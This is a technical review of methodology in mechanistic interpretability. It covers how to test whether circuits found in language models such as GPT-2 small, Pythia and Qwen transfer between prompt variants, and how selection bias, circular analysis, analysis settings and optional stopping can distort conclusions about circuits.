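Both terms use the same test prompts, so a harder variant doesn't automatically produce a shortfall. The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate a variant's floor, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of its test prompts and measured how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the difference that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. For each transfer, they used the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

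The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One of these is in GPT-2 small, between IOI sentences with ordinary names and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". The circuit found on the name sentences scores 0.56 on the letter sentences, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on the letter sentences themselves. The letter circuit scores 0.60 on the name sentences, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. A slower search that disables each connection directly also produced large shortfalls in both directions, so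 the approximation in the usual method is unlikely to be the cause.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. One search may also simply have found a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI sentences that name the giver first scores 0.85 on a passive version of the task ("John was given a drink by"). The circuit found on the passive sentences scores only 0.52 on them. The first circuit will therefore transfer to the passive prompts, but the second may not transfer back, even if the model processes both kinds of sentence in the same way.

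Rai and colleagues had to exclude one more pair because its noise floor was about 122 points. On one of its variants, the full model scored almost the same as the model with every component disabled, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. For Lisa and Katie sentences with margins near zero, comparing the raw margins of the circuit and the model is safer.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

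The variants were known in advance, but a researcher with a set of failures may not know how to group them. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their internal scores and then finding a circuit for each group.

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection contributes to the model's output. Don't average over prompts.
2. Find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score, ignoring signs. Mark these connections 1 and all others 0.
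3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into *K* groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A statistical criterion can choose *K* by comparing the tightness of the groups with that of random data.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
6. Test every circuit on held-out prompts and compare the results with those from random groups of the same sizes.

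When the data contained several tasks, every group in all three models consisted of prompts from a single task. For GPT-2 small, the method formed four IOI groups and three sequence groups. Circuits from the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. Circuits from random groups did not show this split between tasks.

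Results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly separated the two variants. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected by chance. But only four of the seven pairs produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, and random splits showed a boundary for two pairs. For pairs that had transferred in at least one direction, the method wasn't consistently better than random splitting.

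Rai and colleagues also had to set *K*, the number of groups, to the true number of variants, which isn't known for an unexplained set of failures. When the statistical criterion was used to choose *K* instead, the median was ten groups on data with only two or three variants.

The prompts could also end up grouped by wording rather than by mechanism. "Person X" and "Mary" are different kinds of input, and their scores could differ in early layers even if the later computation is the same. Cleanly separated groups may therefore still share a mechanism, which the researcher has to check with the transfer test.

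### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits that look different but can largely replace one another. Their main task is copying, where a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, based on how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models.

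The study used four bands and a control that mixed them in natural proportions. With three samples of prompts per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from different samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore not evidence of specialisation. Most of the variation came from the search, which often found a different circuit when it ran on new prompts of the same kind.

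To test whether the remaining difference mattered, they started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured how much this raised accuracy on that band and on the others.

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original band

An efficiency near 0 would mean that the added connections help only their own band, and an efficiency of 1 would mean that they help every condition equally. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, which gives an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency for any model was 0.81.

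The connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, but those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the connections found in every condition can therefore make circuits seem to have less in common than they do, because it drops a connection if even one search returned a different one in its place.

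The result also held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and only one of the five models did significantly better on the band its circuits came from.

### Could the test have found a difference?

A test that never finds separate mechanisms would also have given these results. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten very small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

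Before the search for circuits, the attention heads in three of the four layers were disabled, and then the MLP layers. In six models, disabling the heads damaged the copying rule but not the table rule, and disabling the MLP layers did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules.

The same pipeline detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore find separate mechanisms when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP layers. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model may be much less distinct.

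The main copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and it found one of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their use of activations from a contrast prompt to disable connections, because it was no longer significant when they used zeros or average values instead.

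The evidence for that explanation is mixed. With zeros, the added connections improved the three largest models by less than half a percentage point on any band, so there was almost no gain to compare across bands. With average values, the own-band advantage grew to about 7 points in two of the models, but the estimates were too noisy to be significant. The safer conclusion is that any specialisation by frequency is small compared with the 12 to 76 points that the added connections gained on their own band.

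A rare mechanism could still exist even if the average effect is small. If 1% of the prompts in a band depended entirely on connections specific to that band, the own-band advantage could be at most 1 point, which is too small for the test to detect reliably.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran patching tests that did not use the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in one). By then the vector may already contain the answer, so the patch could succeed even if the model used different mechanisms to compute the answer in each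 band.

### Why transfer says more than overlap

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the sentence structure or the kind of name. A model may well use the same mechanism for common and rare words but several mechanisms for different sentence structures.

The two groups also interpret similar results differently. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two lower frequency bands scored 92.1% on inputs from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on inputs from the lower ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the low-frequency circuits being larger. The asymmetry didn't appear consistently in subject-verb agreement, where those circuits weren't systematically larger.

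Both studies show how little overlap settles.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, different frequency bands | 0.37 | Mostly works |
| Copying and a memorised table in very small transformers | 0.21 | Fails |
| IOI with names and with letters in GPT-2 small | 0.30 | Fails both ways |
| First and last box in Llama's entity binding | 0.45 | Fails both ways |

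The Llama circuits overlap more than the Pythia circuits, yet only the Pythia circuits transfer. Across all 136 pairs in the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant reached an overlap of only 0.58, so even circuits for the same kind of prompt fall well short of 1.

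Transfer tests can also succeed when the cases don't share a mechanism. The full model "transfers" to every prompt, and a circuit found on a mixture of two groups can transfer to both. The circuits therefore need to be small, and each needs to be found on one group alone.

The test should also keep only the connections the search selected. Many studies keep every output of any component with at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4B, this more lenient method raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, which would hide nearly any difference between circuits.

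### IOI variants and families

Indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small shows that identical components don't guarantee the same behaviour. Nainani and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the receiver's name. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's margin divided by the model's.

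| Prompt | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra mention of the receiver | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

As in the distractor test by Wang and colleagues, the model performs worse, but the circuit's performance hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the practice of testing the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. This leaves only one route from the input through the heads that detect repetition, starting at the second "John", so those heads can't respond to the second "Mary" and the circuit suppresses only "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

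They then searched for new circuits on the two variants. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The model seems to use the same heads but give them more inputs. A researcher who wants to know which heads handle IOI could reasonably keep all three kinds of prompt together. Explaining why the model makes more errors when the receiver's name is repeated would require treating the variants as a separate group, because the original circuit leaves out the inputs that cause those errors.

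Averages can also hide individual prompts on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, lists the inputs on which published circuits perform worst. In one case, the task is to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of its next argument. The full model correctly gives "names", while the circuit gives "image", an argument from the contrast prompt. The failures are milder in the greater-than task, where in one of the ten worst cases both the model and the circuit continue "from the year 1694 to 16" with "95". Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result that the published circuit misses most of GPT-2 small's errors.

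*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that these circuits fall into families linked to the prompt template, and that the same name mover head can carry different internal signals in different templates while still copying the name. They also point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another. The families are therefore a good starting point for dividing an IOI probe set, but they aren't yet evidence that the model solves the task in several ways.

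### Deciding whether to split a probe set

Transfer tests need more prompts than patching by hand does. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. The 900 or so Lisa and Katie sentences are enough to form two groups of about 450. The procedure for GPT-2 small could run as follows.

1. Divide the prompts by properties recorded in the screen, such as template, name order or object. If none of these seems promising, cluster the prompts by their internal scores. In each group, set aside some templates for testing.
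2. Run three circuit searches per group, each on a different sample of its prompts, with the same method and circuit size. Keep the connections that appear in at least two of the three circuits.
3. Test each group's circuit on the held-out prompts of every group, and disable all other connections. Record the margins as well as the faithfulness.
4. Resample whole templates to estimate the noise, and repeat the procedure on random groups of the same sizes.
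5. Add a group of repeated name sequences as a positive control. GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI and sequences fail on each other's task, so a test that can't separate them isn't sensitive enough.
6. Use the results to decide between the options in the table.

| Result for two groups | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer, within the noise | Keep the groups together and find one circuit |
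| Only one transfers | Enlarge the weaker circuit until it does as well on its own group as the other does on its own, then test again. If the result is the same, analyse the groups separately but don't claim two mechanisms |
| Neither transfers, and random groups rarely give this result | Split the probe set |

Even when the groups give similar results, the prompts on which the circuit's margin differs most from the model's are worth reading. If these prompts share a feature, such as an object, they can form a new group for the same test.

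Once the cases are split into groups, a patching experiment can check whether the groups depend on different parts of the model. Suppose one group of Lisa and Katie errors comes from the information about the object and another from the representation of "Katie". Restoring the object information should then correct mainly the first group, and restoring the representation of "Katie" should correct mainly the second. If each repair works equally well on both groups, the split doesn't separate these two causes.

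## How selection biases the conclusion, and how to guard against it

By the time researchers have a probe set and a circuit, they have picked a task, dropped some prompts, looked at the results many times and chosen a way to measure faithfulness. Any of these steps can bias the conclusion, and collecting more prompts in the same way doesn't correct the bias.

### Picking tasks that are easy to explain

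Wang and colleagues call their own work on IOI "streetlight interpretability" because, like someone under a streetlight, they see only the behaviours that the light happens to fall on. They chose IOI largely because it follows a crisp rule. They expected such a task to require discrete steps, carried out by separate components that a researcher could find. They also thought one circuit was more likely to produce most of the behaviour, whereas a looser habit, such as continuing with words that often occur together, might come from many weak influences. As they acknowledge, choosing a task this way favours behaviours that are easy to explain, and IOI probably makes interpretability look easier than it generally is.

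Wang and colleagues had good reason to start with a tractable case. Most earlier circuits came from toy models, and they wanted evidence that the approach could work on a real language model. One success is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often the approach would succeed on other behaviours. Even IOI was less tidy than they had hoped. The margin varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean. They couldn't explain this variation, but suspect that each template uses a slightly different circuit.

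Reporting a success rate helps readers judge this kind of selection. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another as it produces a single answer, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They also said that the examples they published were successes.

The graphs tend to fail on behaviours that depend on attention, because they treat each head's attention as fixed and so don't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another. Anthropic's researchers later said that for many prompts, why heads attend where they do is the crux of the computation, and the graph is useless without it. IOI depends on attention in this way, because its circuit works by controlling where the name mover heads attend. A collection of successful graphs is therefore likely to contain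 too few of these behaviours.

### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often drop the prompts that a model gets wrong because they want to study a working mechanism. But the model can get the remaining prompts right for different reasons. A model that always prefers one of the two names is right on half of a balanced set of prompts. Once a researcher drops the errors, the model's accuracy on the remaining prompts is 100%, and a circuit search will find whatever produces the fixed preference. Keeping a prompt only if the model also gets its contrast prompt right would remove all of these cases.

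*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in studies of factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues (2022) had used 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset, all of which GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, completed correctly. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall the fact when they process the last token of the subject's name. But a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has memorised her birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish.

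Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the 1,209 answers probably rely on shortcuts of this kind. In another check, 365 answers were about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. The two groups may overlap, so between 28% and 58% of the answers are in neither group.

They then built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, each meant to contain one kind of prediction.

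- **Guesswork.** The model predicts something of the right type, such as a city, but the prediction isn't among its top three for at least five rewordings of the question.
- **Shortcuts.** The prediction is stable across rewordings, but the person is invented, so the model can't have memorised anything about them. The prompt also contains one known cue, such as a name that suggests a nationality.
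- **Exact recall.** The prediction is stable and correct, the subject's Wikipedia page is popular, and none of the known cues is present.
- **Ordinary text.** The sentence comes from Wikipedia and doesn't continue with a fact.

To find out which parts of the model mattered, they used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of the prompt and then restores internal states one at a time. They also analysed how information moves between positions. For exact recall, the middle MLP layers were important, as Meng and colleagues had found. For guesses and shortcuts, late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. An average over all 1,209 correct answers would blend these patterns. The middle layers also mattered in ordinary text, so their importance alone doesn't show that a model is recalling a fact.

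The exact-recall and shortcut sets differ in their subjects as well as in how the model reaches its answer. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set has 1,322 prompts based on only 191 facts, all about popular subjects, while the shortcut set uses invented people. Some of the difference in the model's internals could come from processing familiar and unfamiliar names.

### Finding and testing an effect on the same data

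*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to decide what to test and then to test it. Neuroscientists also call this double dipping. In a typical case, researchers record neurons before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons seem to fire more afterward and the active ones less, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern even without treatment. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of brain activity during memory recall, cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues on circular analysis.

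The same thing can happen in a search for important attention heads. Suppose a researcher patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 20 prompts, and no head has a real average effect. If the change in margin varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for one head has a standard error of 0.11. The largest of the 144 averages will be about 0.29, which looks like a clear effect. The same head's average on 20 new prompts should be about zero.

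A correction for multiple comparisons handles this if the researcher scanned the heads once and did nothing else. But they may also have dropped a template, tried another metric and added a few prompts. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* points out that double dipping often spreads over months, as researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. They then can't tell how many comparisons to correct for.

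One remedy is to skip the selection. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* looked for connections across the whole brain instead of only between the most active regions. The most active regions were almost absent from the networks it found, so starting with them would have produced very different results. In IOI, a researcher who kept only the heads that contribute directly to the final margin could miss the S-inhibition heads.

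### Choosing the settings

Researchers who agree on the task and the prompts still have to choose a search method, a way to disable components, a metric and a rule for the size of the circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on such choices, using IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale combined options for seven kinds of setting, all taken from published implementations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it is small, moderate or large, and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

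Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a claim. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of the results) was a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was a small circuit mainly in late layers.

The disagreement rate is 1 minus the sum of each claim's squared share, with a tiny correction for not drawing the same combination twice. If the claim mentions only the layers, the shares are 47.9% early, 43.6% late and 8.5% middle. The rate is then 1 − (0.229 + 0.190 + 0.007), or about 57%.

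Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one setting.

| Setting that everyone shares | Remaining disagreement | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Way of disabling components | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Rule for circuit size | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Type of contrast prompt | 70.9% | 2.2 |
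| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric therefore matters far more than the prompt variant, but the study had only two prompt variants, so it can't show the effect of a larger change. Prompts can still matter, since Rai and colleagues found that IOI circuits didn't transfer between ordinary names and "Person X" in either direction.

The 73.2% probably also overstates how much published circuits would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time. Few researchers would publish a circuit that does no better than guessing. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim.

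When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random sets of connections of the same sizes. This suggests that the searches do find some structure, but two analysts could still disagree more than a quarter of the time about where in the model it is.

The size rule also produced no circuit for 52.3% of the combinations. One of the four metrics lost almost none of its combinations and supplied 52% of the results, while another lost 78% of its combinations. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but hasn't yet run it.

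### Keeping the search separate from the test

Researchers can take several precautions before they start confirming a result. For the Lisa and Katie failure, they could work as follows.

1. **Split the data.** Explore one part, the discovery set, and keep the other, the confirmation set, for the final test. The split should follow the claim, as the unit for resampling does: hold out whole templates for a claim about sentences of this kind, and names as well for a claim about women's names.
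2. **Freeze the rule.** Before opening the confirmation set, write down which prompts count, which component to patch, how to measure the effect and which result would count against the hypothesis.
3. **Hide the outcomes during selection.** Whoever removes awkward sentences or chooses contrast prompts shouldn't see the margins. Otherwise, they may notice awkward wording mainly in the sentences that contradict the hypothesis.
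4. **Report every case screened.** Give the number of prompts at each stage and the reason for each loss. Readers of *Fragile Reasoning*, for example, can't tell what taking the first 60 flips left out.
5. **Preregister the plan.** Publish it with a date before the confirmatory run, and log any later changes.

Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the thresholds in advance, drafting an abstract for each possible outcome, and recording whether each change to the plan came before or after Mahale saw the result it affected. One hypothesis was that the discovered circuits and random ones would be equally stable, but Mahale reports that this was wrong.

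Another planned comparison tested whether the claims differed more than the circuits' behaviour did. It passed its threshold overall, but failed at six of the ten circuit sizes. Preregistration kept Mahale from choosing the comparison to suit the result, but the plan could still mix circuits of very different sizes, and it did.

None of this rules out exploration. A pattern that someone notices in the confirmation set is a hypothesis for the next set.

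### Looking at results during the run

A patching experiment produces results one prompt at a time, so researchers may be tempted to stop when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. If there is no real effect, testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

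*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) suggests using confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true average. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

In the simplest version, each prompt has a score *Y* between 0 and 1, and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. For a fixed number of prompts *n*, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) on either side of the average. To allow for repeated looks, the method replaces δ with a smaller value at each step, δ(*n*) = 6δ / (π²*n*²). These values never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. At 2,000 prompts, this widens the interval from ±0.030 to ±0.070.

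A second version is much more precise when the scores vary little. For each possible average *m*, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that *m* is the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 1 + λ(*Y* − *m*) after each prompt, where *Y* is the prompt's score and the bet size λ depends only on earlier scores. If *m* is the true average, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out any *m* for which it does.

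Suppose every prompt scores 0.97 and λ is 0.5. Against *m* = 0.90, the money grows by 3.5% with each prompt and passes 20 units after 88 prompts.

Asiaee tried both versions on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, scoring each circuit by how much of the clean margin it restores. For the largest circuit, the betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the average score was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,875. In simulations that checked the interval after every ten samples, both versions' intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

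Researchers who notice a failure tend to look for more like it, which makes the failure rate seem higher than it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects for this when the researcher changes which interventions to run, and the same arithmetic works for prompts. Suppose ten objects should appear equally often, and a model fails on 90% of prompts with "the keys" and on 10% of the others. The true failure rate is 18%, even if most of the prompts tested contain "the keys".

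A researcher who draws half the prompts normally and uses only prompts about keys for the other half will see keys in 55% of prompts and failures in 54%. They can correct this by weighting each prompt by its intended probability divided by its actual probability. A prompt with keys gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, and every other prompt gets a weight of 2. The weighted failure rate is again 18%.

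Oversampling likely failures doesn't always save time. Asiaee compared sampling methods on a small image classifier, using five random seeds, by counting the runs needed to show that a poor explanation was poor and that a good one was good. Plain random sampling needed the fewest runs at the median in both cases.

These intervals apply only to the prompts, interventions and metric that the researcher has declared. Anyone who scans many heads still needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Asiaee also clips scores to the range 0 to 1, so a circuit that does better than the full model counts as perfect, which is a drawback for a study of failures.

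### A failed test and a frozen rule

Hu and colleagues used most of these guards in a study of Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, each more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. They took 500 multiple-choice exam questions, each with six published rewrites. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly as originally worded. Qwen answered about 8% of the rewrites incorrectly, and Gemma 7%.

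The margin on the original question was already a good predictor of these flips. It ranked a harmful rewrite above a harmless one 79% of the time in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. Adding two measures of how far the rewrite moved the hidden state raised these figures to 91% and 95%. But Hu and colleagues had picked the layers for these measures using the same questions. When they applied the frozen Qwen score to a different set of questions, it reached 93%, while the margin alone reached 96%. That set had only 15 failures, so the margin's lead could be due to chance, but the score's earlier advantage did not carry over.

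They then looked for a component in Qwen that could repair the failures. They patched the component's output at the last token of the original question into the run on the rewritten question. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions.

| Test | Cases | Repaired by the patch | Repaired by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule, held-out questions | 244 rewrites, 3 failures | 0 of 3 | Not compared |
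| Revised rule, 250 new questions | 621 rewrites, 27 failures | 13 of 27 | 0 of 108 random changes |
| Same component, four answer orders | 2,152 rewrite-order combinations, 37 failures | 16 of 37 | 0 of 148 random changes; 10 of 148 changes taken from other questions |

Hu and colleagues' first rule was to choose the component with the best average effect across all rewrites. On held-out questions, that average effect was indistinguishable from zero for all three types of rewrite. Looking back at the discovery data, they saw that the patch moved the margin in the opposite direction to the rewrite, so the increases and decreases cancelled out in the average.

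They therefore wrote a new rule that chose a component only by its effect on failures. The rule selected the attention output of layer 54, and they froze this choice before running the model on 250 new questions. The repair rate, 13 of 27 failures, has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 66% if the failures are independent.

Reporting the negative result shows that the claim had changed. The patch helps some answers that a rewrite has already broken, but its average effect across all rewrites of the new questions was again indistinguishable from zero.

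Selecting failures also favours the patch. In each case, the original answer was right and the new one wrong, so moving an influential component back towards the original run should tend to help. Random directions don't control for this. A better control is an equally large change taken from another question whose right answer has the same letter. These changes repaired 10 of 148 cases (7%), while the patch from the question itself repaired 43%. Making the right letter more likely may therefore explain a small part of the effect, but not most of it.

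Qwen's answers also depended on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues tried four orders and kept only the questions that Qwen answered correctly in all of them, which excluded 12 of the 27 earlier failures. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four.

Someone who had tested only one order of the options might have concluded that these rewrites confuse the model, but most of them do so only in a particular order. There is some consistency across orders, since four rewrites failed in more than one, and only about one would do so by chance at the overall failure rate of 1.7%. The equivalent check for IOI is to run a sentence in both name orders before classing it as a failure.

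In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues hid the outcomes while searching for new failures. A program generated rewrites of 241 new questions, filtered out those that seemed to change the task, and ranked the rest using the score from the first study. After three rounds of rewriting the riskiest candidates, it kept four high-risk rewrites and two low-risk controls for each question. The researchers checked Qwen's answers to the rewrites only after this selection. Qwen failed on 20.0% of the risky rewrites and 2.5% of the controls. Because each question supplied both kinds in the same proportion, the difference didn't arise from the search picking harder questions.

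Before checking the answers, the researchers also grouped the rewrites by the kind of change made, hoping to find a new type that reliably causes failures. None of the 12 groups gave a clear rule that applied across questions, so they left that part of the plan blank rather than name a category after seeing which rewrites had failed. The search still found many failing prompts, and a different generator or way of grouping might have found a reusable category. But a category named after seeing the answers would have needed its own test on new questions.
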